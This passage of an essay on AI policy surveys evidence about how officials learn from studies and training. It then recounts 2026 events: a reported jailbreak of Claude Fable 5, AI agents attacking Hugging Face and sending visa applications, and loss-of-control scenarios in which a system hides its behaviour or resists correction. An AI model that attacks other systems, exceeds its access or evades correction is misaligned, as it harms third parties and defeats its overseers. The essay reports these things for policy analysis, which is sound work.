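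The trial results had surprisingly little effect on which wordings cities adopted. Cities adopted 30% of the wordings that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse. They adopted 38% of the wordings with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, but with so few trials, that gap could be due to chance.

Whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter mattered most. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases where they had, and in 6 of 52 where the letter was new. Academics and specialists predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. Somebody already has the job of sending an existing letter, and changing its wording takes little work. After a trial of a new letter, nobody has the job of sending it again, and the cities that dropped new letters sent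 nothing.

The researchers did not assign old and new letters at random, so departments with an existing letter may also have cared more about the problem. But the gap was just as large between departments of the same city, and it did not shrink after accounting for other features of the trials. The Brazilian data fit the same explanation. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed them and found that the research talk seemed to persuade municipalities more often if they were already sending taxpayers something, although the researchers note that another model could also account for this.

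If AI policy works the same way, a government will find it easier to add questions about AI to a safety report that companies already file than to set up a new licensing body, however good the evidence for the new body. Even after convincing an official, advocates would still need to find an existing procedure to change, or someone willing to take responsibility for a new one.

When asked what would most help them adopt successful wordings, city employees chose leaders making it a priority, ahead of money, staff or training. They rated stronger evidence among the least useful. These are only employees' beliefs, but they suggest that a department may know what works and do nothing until somebody with authority cares about it. This helps the case for insider influence, although that person could be either a safety-minded appointee or an ordinary official persuaded by events or a briefing.

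### Teaching people to judge evidence

Officials who do pay attention to evidence may still misread it. A textbook rule describes how far a new study should change someone's mind:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study's result − old estimate)

Here *k* = *p* / (*p* + *s*), where *p* is the variance of the person's existing belief (how unsure they are) and *s* is the variance of the study's result (how imprecise it is). Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points and sees a study that found 4. If *p* and *s* are equal, *k* is ½ and the new estimate should be 3. If the study is less precise and *s* is three times *p*, *k* is ¼ and the new estimate should be 2.5.

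In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether people follow this rule. They recruited 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Each participant gave a range of likely effects for a programme, saw invented results, and then gave a new range. The results were randomly better or worse than expected, and randomly precise or vague.

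Participants responded more to good news than to bad news. With extreme answers excluded, their *k* was about 0.17 higher when the result beat their expectations. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, though the evidence for this is weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculated how both habits would affect someone who read six typical studies. That person would expect an effect of 4.5 points, when the rule gives 4.1, and would put the answer within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should be 3.2.

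The policymakers initially had higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But the researchers were not significantly better at interpreting the new evidence. Replacing officials with academics might make a government's expectations more modest, but it probably wouldn't make the government better at learning from new results.

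A bias towards good news would weaken the idea that events will educate officials about AI. An official who hopes that current safeguards are enough would learn more readily from a test the safeguards passed than from one they failed. But officials may not have this bias. The Brazilian officials reacted about equally to good and bad news, although Hjort and colleagues could not measure this precisely.

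Vivalt and Coville also measured a small decision, in which participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. The researchers carried out one participant's choice, picked at random. Participants who had seen larger estimates for cash transfers gave 7.1 percentage points more of the money to cash transfers, compared with an average share of 36.4%. Those who had seen vaguer estimates gave 8.4 points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research. So participants took account of uncertainty when dividing the money, though not as fully as they should have.

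Participants responded more sensibly to precision when they saw how many people a study covered than when they saw the equivalent statistical range. The Brazilian officials also gave more weight to larger studies. Someone briefing a minister on tests of AI models would probably do better to say how many attempts the testers made than to quote a margin of error.

A more ambitious approach is to teach officials how evidence works. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment at an academy in Pakistan that trains deputy ministers. The roughly 200 deputy ministers who took part were first-year recruits, selected by an exam that some 15,000 people took. These recruits will go on to carry out policy and advise ministers. A lottery gave some of them *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out what causes what, and gave the others a self-help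 book. Each group wrote two essays on its book, watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it. The academy graded the work and gave prizes for the best essays.

Several months later, the recruits who had studied statistics rated quantitative evidence 50% more important than the others did, with no change in their view of qualitative evidence. They also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's own exams on research methods and public policy. Mehmood and colleagues had not asked for these exams, so the recruits were not simply giving the answers the researchers wanted.

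The recruits then chose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, a choice that officials of their rank faced at the time. The researchers suggested the computer labs to everyone, then showed everyone a summary of a trial in which deworming had raised earnings by 13% twenty years later. Among those with the statistics training, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The whole increase came from people who had previously expected a smaller benefit, as one would hope. Among those who had read the self-help book, some recruits' estimates moved away from the trial's result or overshot it.

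That choice was hypothetical, but Mehmood and colleagues reported in 2023 that the training had also changed official decisions. A year later, the trained recruits were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by trial evidence and recommended three times as much money. Their recommendations for policies without such evidence did not change.

If this result holds up, it is the best evidence that a course can raise officials' general ability and change what they do. But the public registration of the funding outcome dates from December 2022, more than a year after the recruits' training ended, so it cannot rule out that the researchers chose this outcome after seeing the data. The researchers also planned to repeat the training with 300 tax officers and track the tax collected, but in January 2023 they had yet to analyse the data. Conditions were also favourable, since new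 recruits, unlike ministers, have time to write essays and a reason to please the academy.

The course also changed which kinds of evidence the recruits valued. They offered more money for randomised trials and half as much for data that showed only a correlation. That preference is sensible for choosing school programmes, but nobody can run a randomised trial of losing control of AI. An official who has learned to wait for trials might give too little weight to a warning about something that has never happened.

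Training in forecasting may be closer to what AI policy requires, because forecasters must estimate the probability of events without a trial to rely on. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training in probability made volunteers' forecasts of world events more accurate. Accuracy is a form of general competence, but the volunteers weren't deciding policy. A better forecaster in office might still face the inertia that DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities.

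### Whose views does training carry?

A course can make people more capable and also move them towards the teacher's opinions. The best evidence comes from the United States, where a large share of federal judges took the same economics course.

The legal scholar Henry Manne founded the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which was part of the law and economics movement. The movement judges laws and rulings largely by their economic effects. Almost half of all federal judges took the institute's course between 1976 and 1999, according to *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026). The course lasted two to three weeks, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas both attended, as In These Times reported in *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. Manne claimed that the course had only a diffuse influence and no direct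 effect on how judges decided cases.

Ash and colleagues tested this with the published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, so judges who had always been conservative could not make the course appear to have an effect. They also controlled for changes over time within each region's court, because a general move to the right among judges in the 1980s could otherwise have looked like a result of the course.

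After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also made more conservative decisions in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, preferred laxer enforcement of competition law, and gave more and longer prison sentences. Judges have great authority, and some of these changes affected how long defendants spent in prison.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the available figures come from early versions of the work. In their 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues found that after a Supreme Court ruling gave judges more freedom over sentencing, those who had taken the course gave sentences 20%, or ten months, longer. For some kinds of decision, whether a judge had taken the course predicted their choices better than party did. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen cite a 2021 version as showing that economics training explains up to 30% of the judiciary's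 recent shift towards economic conservatism. Chen is also an author of the study by Ash and colleagues.

The judges did not enter the course by lottery, so some of the change might have happened without it. A judge already becoming more interested in markets might have applied for that reason. Ash and colleagues answer that judges of every background wanted to attend, and that the course was regularly oversubscribed and admitted applicants in order of application. The timing also supports them. A draft quoted by The Intercept (2018) described a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against federal labour and environmental agencies after the course, whereas a gradual change of mind would probably have appeared in the years before it as well. This is weaker evidence than the Brazilian lottery but much stronger than a comparison between judges who attended and judges who didn't.

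In the 2017 draft, judges who had not taken the course also began using more economic language when they worked alongside judges who had. Judges who had taken it also affected the outcome of criminal appeals in which a colleague wrote the opinion. If officials pass on what they learn in this way, training some members of a committee or department may influence others.

We can't tell from the study whether these judges became more competent or only more conservative, because that would require knowing which rulings were right. An admirer of the course could argue that the judges all moved in the same direction because they had all been making the same mistake of ignoring the economic costs of regulation. A critic could answer that economists disagree about regulation and prison, so a neutral course would have pushed some judges one way and some the other.

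In the delegation model, training that only reduced an official's errors (*v*) would not change the distance between the official's aims and the group's (*b*). The judges' course did change *b*, at least for anyone who cared about regulation, and it may also have lowered *v*. For someone who wanted less regulation, it made sitting judges better allies without requiring any new appointments.

This makes the two routes harder to separate than Ngo and Collman's exchange suggests. The Federalist Society changed the courts by helping to choose judges, while Manne's course changed how existing judges voted, whichever president had appointed them. A course on AI risk could similarly change what senior officials decide. Its teachers might sincerely describe it as competence training, but an outsider who distrusts the AI safety community would have good reason to ask who chose the reading list.

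The courts suited this method as well as they had suited the Federalist Society. Judges could spare two or three weeks for a course that might affect decades of rulings, while a minister may have an hour for a briefing. Even among judges, the effect is only an average: Ginsburg and Thomas took the same course and disagreed for decades on the Supreme Court.

Training about AI can also push officials in opposite directions. *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) describes a later experiment in Pakistan that randomly assigned senior civil servants to workshops on AI, and some officials to training in what the researchers call AI fairness activism. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to put more money into digital services, while the fairness training reduced both. Members of the public, using an online platform, gave higher ratings to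 the efforts of civil servants who had taken the AI workshops, particularly over land disputes, and lower ratings to those who had taken the fairness training.

Both courses changed stated beliefs and official decisions. Nobody knows the right amount to spend on AI, so these results don't show that the group that spent more was more competent, or that the fairness training made anyone less competent. The public's ratings suggest that the AI workshops improved service, but people in a land dispute mostly notice whether an official deals with their case quickly, and are less likely to notice if an automated system has treated someone else unfairly.

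The result is awkward for people who fear losing control of AI, because training government officials in AI may make them better at introducing it and keener to do so. Whether they also become more careful depends on what else the course covers.

### Briefing legislators about AI

Most attempts to inform politicians about AI risk are much shorter than these courses. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed American state legislators about AI policy, building some emails around a story and others around expert information. The stories did about as well as the expert information in getting legislators to engage, for example by following a link. This suggests that campaigners can reach legislators without a technical report, but engagement measures attention, so it gives little reason to think that the legislators learned much.

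ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, has gone further by meeting lawmakers in person. By its own account in February 2026, it had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had signed in support of its campaign. Signing is riskier for a politician than clicking a link because journalists and constituents can see it. If all 112 had attended a briefing, up to three-quarters of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed would have supported its campaign.

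We can't tell from the figures how many of these lawmakers the briefings persuaded. ControlAI reports its own results and has an interest in a high count. It also chose whom to approach, and the lawmakers chose whether to meet. Even in Brazil, where the invitations were random, younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend. Lawmakers who agree to meet a group that warns about AI are probably more worried about it than those who decline.

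Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the 112 would have signed after reading a one-page letter. The meetings would then have added 32 signatures, about one for every five people briefed. If only 20 would have signed after reading the letter, the meetings would have added 92. The public total is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth.

A signature also isn't a policy decision. When ControlAI gave these figures, the UK had no law of the kind it was asking for. Ministers control most of what Parliament passes. A supportive backbencher can ask questions, propose amendments and put pressure on the government, but can't adopt a policy alone, as a Brazilian mayor can with a tax letter. The support may still matter later if a government needs votes for a bill or fears losing one. The briefings also carry only one message, that powerful AI is dangerous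 and needs binding rules. A lawmaker could accept that and still be unable to tell a good AI bill from a bad one.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington non-profit, lobbied the US Congress for similar AI safety rules and drafted a model bill that would have required developers of the most capable systems to get permits. Congress did not pass it, and the centre closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. Its closure is better evidence about donors than about persuasion, because a campaign's funding does not always depend on its progress. But groups that close also stop publishing results, so published figures come mostly from campaigns that did well enough to survive.

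A campaign could measure the effect of its briefings at little extra expense. It could list the lawmakers who agree to a meeting, brief a random half of them now and the rest six months later, and compare the two halves just before the second round of briefings. Signatures would be easiest to count, but parliamentary questions, amendments and votes would be better evidence of changed decisions. A short test on the contents of an AI bill would show whether the lawmakers had learned anything beyond the campaign's message.

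## Do governments act sensibly once the danger is visible?

Ngo's case for competence depends on the assumption that decision-makers who never worried about AI will respond well once its dangers are plain. No experiment can test that directly, but COVID-19 is a useful comparison because almost every government faced the same obvious danger at about the same time. The events of 2026 are a closer test because AI systems caused enough trouble that year to make governments respond, especially the US government.

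### COVID-19

Before the pandemic, two scorecards rated how prepared countries were for a major outbreak. The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary assessment that the World Health Organization launched after the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16. The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. If such preparation leads to a good response, countries with high scores should have had fewer infections, or fewer deaths among infected people.

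Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested this with estimates for 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. A country with an old population will lose more of its infected people however good its government is, so they adjusted death rates for age, weight, smoking and other influences. They also adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income and crowding. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures of things governments can influence.

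Neither preparedness scorecard predicted infection or death rates, and neither did hospital beds, health spending or other measures of health-care capacity. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all ranked low on preparedness but had low infection and death rates after the adjustments.

Trust was a better guide to infections. Countries where people trusted the government, or one another, had fewer of them, and so, to a lesser extent, did countries with less corruption. Bollyky and colleagues calculated the effect of raising every country to at least the level of trust in Denmark, which ranks about a quarter of the way down from the top. If trust really caused the difference, infections worldwide would have been 12.9% lower with Denmark's trust in government and 40.3% lower with its trust in other people. However, neither kind of trust predicted how many infected people died.

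Vaccination may be part of the explanation, since it was more common in high-trust countries that could get vaccines easily. But high-trust countries also had fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were available, and Bollyky and colleagues could not establish why.

These results look bad for competence and good for legitimacy, but the measures don't quite match what Ngo means by either word. The scorecards rate things like laboratories, not the people in charge. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that the scores miss poor leadership and dysfunctional politics, and the ability to lead well in a crisis is a large part of Ngo's broad competence. The study's closest measure of that competence, an index of government effectiveness based on the perceived quality of public services, also had no significant relation to infections or death rates. That is some evidence that a generally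 well-run state won't cope with whatever happens, but we can't infer much about how a country's leaders handle confusion from the quality of its public services.

Legitimacy in Ngo's sense is also narrower than trust in government or in one's neighbours, since it concerns only the people who warn about AI. The nearest equivalent in the study is trust in science, which had no significant relation to either rate. Trust also probably matters less for carrying out AI policy than for controlling a virus, because a rule about the most capable AI models requires a few companies to obey rather than millions of people to change their behaviour. Public trust may still decide whether such a rule passes and survives, but we can't infer that from infection rates.

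The study was not designed to identify causes. The researchers compared each measure with the outcomes separately, so the link with trust may partly reflect other differences between countries. For example, people trusted one another least in countries with high inequality and corruption. About 61% of the variation in infections also remained unexplained.

Poor records may also have hidden some benefits of preparation. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, linked preparedness to more complete data. A country that misses many infections can look more successful than one that counts them carefully. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for this with estimates of excess deaths, but such estimates are least reliable where records are worst. Their figures also leave out the harm caused by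 lockdowns, so a government that kept infections down looks good even if its lockdowns did excessive harm.

COVID-19 therefore gives little support to the idea that governments respond well once a danger is visible. The estimated infection rate ranged from about 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, and large differences remained after the adjustments. Governments also had advantages they may lack with AI. They received new figures every day, and those that handled the first wave badly could do better in the next.

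### The recall of Claude Fable 5

The first AI development of 2026 to worry many officials was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that raised fears about cyberattacks. Anthropic initially gave it only to selected users. Charbel-Raphael (2026) writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* that the European Union's AI Act did not cover the model because this limited release did not put it on the European market. Charbel-Raphael co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and spends much of his time advising officials.

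In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the US government to examine the most capable models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. The response was quick but mild. Testing a model before release could teach officials a lot about it, but companies were free to refuse.

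The government took a much stronger step the same month. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use. The model has the same underlying capabilities as the more restricted Mythos 5 but more safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the Commerce Department as the source of the order. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

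Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get round their safeguards. Most of the public detail comes from one side, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company believed that the government had learned of the technique from a report, but did not say who had shared it.

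Anthropic said that the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If this account is right, the order took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems while leaving attackers with equally good ones. But the government may have known more than it told the company.

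Officials may also have had other reasons for the order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It is hard to tell how much of the order came from fear of a jailbreak and how much from the dispute with Anthropic.

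The government began to relent on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in the company's words (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Bove puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable returned the next day.

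Anthropic had added safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The company also promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. These promises may prove more useful than the ban, since a common scale would help officials tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

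The episode partly supports Ngo's view. Officials who saw a danger acted at once, against a company worth about a trillion dollars, and an 18-day interruption is a small mistake compared with a permanent loss of control. In the delegation model's terms, the doubtful part was the government's accuracy (*v*), since its aim was stricter than that of Anthropic, a company unusually worried about AI risk. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process based on technical facts. It has an obvious commercial interest in this position, but a government that can't separate dangerous findings from routine ones will also let some dangerous models through.

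### What officials learned, and what they missed

On the day Fable returned, Charbel-Raphael wrote that Mythos and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had done more to wake people up than any open letter. But he added that "people have updated on cyber but not yet on biorisks and loss of control". This is one man's impression, formed mainly in France and in international bodies. He doesn't say how many officials he had in mind, though he has more contact with officials than most commentators do.

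His observation supports Ngo's point that events can persuade people whom campaigners could not. But overall it gives more support to Collman, who had argued that some risks might become much clearer while others stayed hidden. The two risks that officials had not yet grasped included loss of control, the community's main fear.

Officials would naturally learn about cyber risk first, because software flaws turn up constantly, specialists can check whether each one is real, and most do limited damage. Governments also already have agencies that deal with them. An AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction would provide no such small warnings. The same could be true of a biological weapon designed with AI, if the first clear case is a catastrophe.

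Charbel-Raphael describes a UNESCO working group that was drafting a report on "red lines" for AI. The draft covered ways people should not use AI, but nothing that AI systems themselves should never do, and it largely left out loss of control. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which the group accepted. The drafters were evidently willing to include the subject, but someone who already worried about it had to raise it. That person did not need a post at UNESCO, so the example supports safety-minded advice more than safety-minded appointments.

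### Promises after the summer's incidents

The problem that officials had missed became visible on a small scale over the summer, through the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In July, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The applications probably did little harm, but AI systems had now interfered with other people's computers without an outside attacker directing them.

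The companies paused some of their work, but the federal government relied mainly on promises. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. On 29 September he and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. He called the commitments "morally binding" and the approach "self-policing".

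The companies agreed to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining access they were not meant to have. They also promised an internal team to check that these controls work, and outside audits and evaluations. As Crowell & Moring note, Trump signed an order the same day telling the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

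The Accord covers the right subjects, including the behaviour that caused the trouble. Outside auditors could find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no legal penalty, and it is most likely to break one when a competitor is about to overtake it.

In June, one reported jailbreak had led the government to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people, but an actual attack by AI agents was followed by a page of promises. The difference is less surprising given that officials could apply existing export controls to Anthropic with a letter, while no comparable procedure existed for agents that misbehave during a company's own tests. DellaVigna and colleagues found something similar in American cities, which were far more likely to keep a letter's new wording after a trial if they had already been sending that kind of letter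 beforehand.

### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton was new to intelligence. A photograph with Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) shows him at his Senate confirmation hearing on 15 July. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. The force has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027.

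The task force met within two weeks. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), it asked the president's council of science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Biology and control, the two subjects Charbel-Raphael had found missing in July, were therefore on the American government's list by mid-October. The charter reportedly also proposes considering whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

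Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat". He said he had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected, and that companies are responsible for what their products do. Hindustan Times reports that he has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

Ngo could fairly cite some of this as evidence for his view. A senior official facing a new problem borrowed methods that have worked in another field, and began with incident reports, which cost little and would show the government how often AI systems misbehave. The review also came soon after the summer's incidents, by government standards.

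The response is still weak as a defence against loss of control. Holding a company responsible works when someone can stop its product and compensate the victims, and neither is possible after an irreversible failure. A review of "model control" could cover only agents that break into websites, and not whether a more capable system might hide what it is doing. Collman warned that people would judge a response by the risks they had already noticed, and by that standard a crackdown on hacking agents could seem adequate.

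Some members of Congress doubted that even the visible risks would get a lasting response. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity. The president can set up a task force quickly on his own authority, but he or a successor can close it with the same speed.

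### The November outages

Officials understood cybersecurity earliest of all the AI risks, so their record there should be the most favourable to Ngo. By October, AI was helping people find software flaws so quickly that specialists called the month "Black October". *Дальше будет хуже* ("It will get worse", 2026), an article in the Russian technology outlet CNews, reports that Microsoft issued more than 1,400 fixes that month, about ten times its usual number. Within a week in November, several large American systems failed. The dates and explanations in this table come from CNews, Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) and NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*.

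| Date | What failed | Explanation from the organisation or officials |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A network change, unrelated to AI or a cyberattack |
| 13 November | Commercial flights across the United States | Routers in Texas and Arkansas flooded the system with data, for unknown reasons |
| 16 November | Banking, including JPMorgan Chase | A software bug, unrelated to a cyberattack |
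| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud | A faulty update to internal systems |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified internal network | Maintenance, which Clayton said involved fixing a flaw found largely with AI |

At the time, only the National Security Agency's outage had a confirmed connection with AI. Experts quoted in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) thought hurried security fixes were probably a major factor in the disruptions generally. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, said emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. CNews blames faulty security updates for most of the failures, but this is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase said.

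The administration presented the disruption as a sign that America was leading the effort to harden its systems. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' fixes were sometimes causing short-term disruption. That may be worth accepting, since a day without email does less damage than a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, told CNA that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

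But defenders have to know which flaws to fix first. VulnCheck, a security company, counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of only 1,363 that attackers had exploited. A government agency with enough specialists could help companies identify the dangerous flaws, so that they could fix those at once and test the other fixes properly.

The United States was instead weakening the agency best placed to do this. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office, Mother Jones reports, and in the spring the administration had proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million. When a House committee asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin in November whether the cuts had been a mistake, he did not answer directly. Sean Cairncross, who led cybersecurity policy at the White House, left voluntarily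 on 20 November, according to CNews. Congress still had to decide on the agency's funding before its money ran out in December.

This is the clearest evidence in 2026 against relying on visible danger alone. Senior officials described the problem accurately but still did not restore the staff they needed to deal with it. Experienced staff take years to replace, so a government that waits for a crisis may become concerned too late to do much. The failure doesn't favour insider influence either, because a safety-minded minister would have inherited the same depleted agency. It does support Ngo's advice about competence, provided that governments build that competence before the danger is obvious.

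### The alert channel with China

Some precautions need another country's help. At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under the control of human judgement. The next talks were due in Shenzhen the following week, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

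The two governments were acting before any AI incident had caused a crisis between them, even though they were competing over the same technology and Trump was rejecting stronger rules at home. An early warning could also stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But just before the talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, officials who discover that one of their country's systems has escaped control would have to decide under pressure whether to admit it to their main rival.

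## What have safety-minded people achieved inside government?

When AI began causing visible trouble in 2026, few people in government understood it well. Safety-minded people had spent several years trying to change that by paying for staff in government offices, advising ministers and helping to set up public institutes that test AI models. Most of this work is private, but three of its reported results are public enough to examine: the British institute that grew out of a 2023 taskforce, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the American institute that came with it.

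### How people get in

The most organised route into government is a fellowship, in which a charity pays a specialist to work in a government office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs one for people who know about AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It selects the fellows, trains them in policy work and helps each one find a place at a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. According to a Horizon recruitment notice, it then funds them to work full time for one or two years, on salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. When the funding ends, they look for a permanent job.

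The host gets an expert it would have struggled to hire. Governments hire slowly and pay technical people much less than companies do, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an appraisal for donors. The fellow gets contacts and experience that make a permanent post easier to win. Open Philanthropy, the large funder of AI safety work, had earlier run a similar scheme, which it described in *Technology Policy Fellowship*. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of the US Congress, and Talos prepares people for AI policy work in Europe.

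Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows when Founders Pledge appraised it. By July 2026 it had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Their hosts have included the Departments of State and Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with China. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship.

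Much of Horizon's money has come from the AI safety community's main donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The largest grant in the tax filings collected on Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page is $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple are also Open Philanthropy's main funders. Another $17.4 million came through three organisations that pass on other people's donations, so the filings don't show who gave it.

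The closest thing to an independent evaluation of Horizon is an appraisal by Founders Pledge, which interviewed fellows and people who work in American policy. The fellows said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers, and it did not try to measure any effect on policy. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, so many of the 90% might have done so without Horizon. Horizon could learn more by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, and by comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one.

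A hundred fellows also aren't necessarily a hundred safety-minded insiders. Founders Pledge presents the programme as a way to give government more expertise, which it thinks would protect against both too much regulation and too little. This aim is close to Ngo's idea of broad competence. But donors who fear an AI catastrophe presumably hope that some fellows will share their concern, and a congressional office can't easily tell which kind of help it is getting.

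More senior people often come in by other routes. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US agency can borrow an expert from a university or think tank, which keeps the person on its payroll. While he was in the Biden White House, Jason Matheny used the Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. According to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan then became one of the main architects of the limits on advanced chip sales to China.

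Open Philanthropy had supplied almost all of the centre's funding, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. The newspaper itself points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so Open Philanthropy could have had an effect without changing anybody's opinion. By paying for a centre full of people who studied AI and security, it made them the obvious people to call when the White House wanted help.

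### The British taskforce

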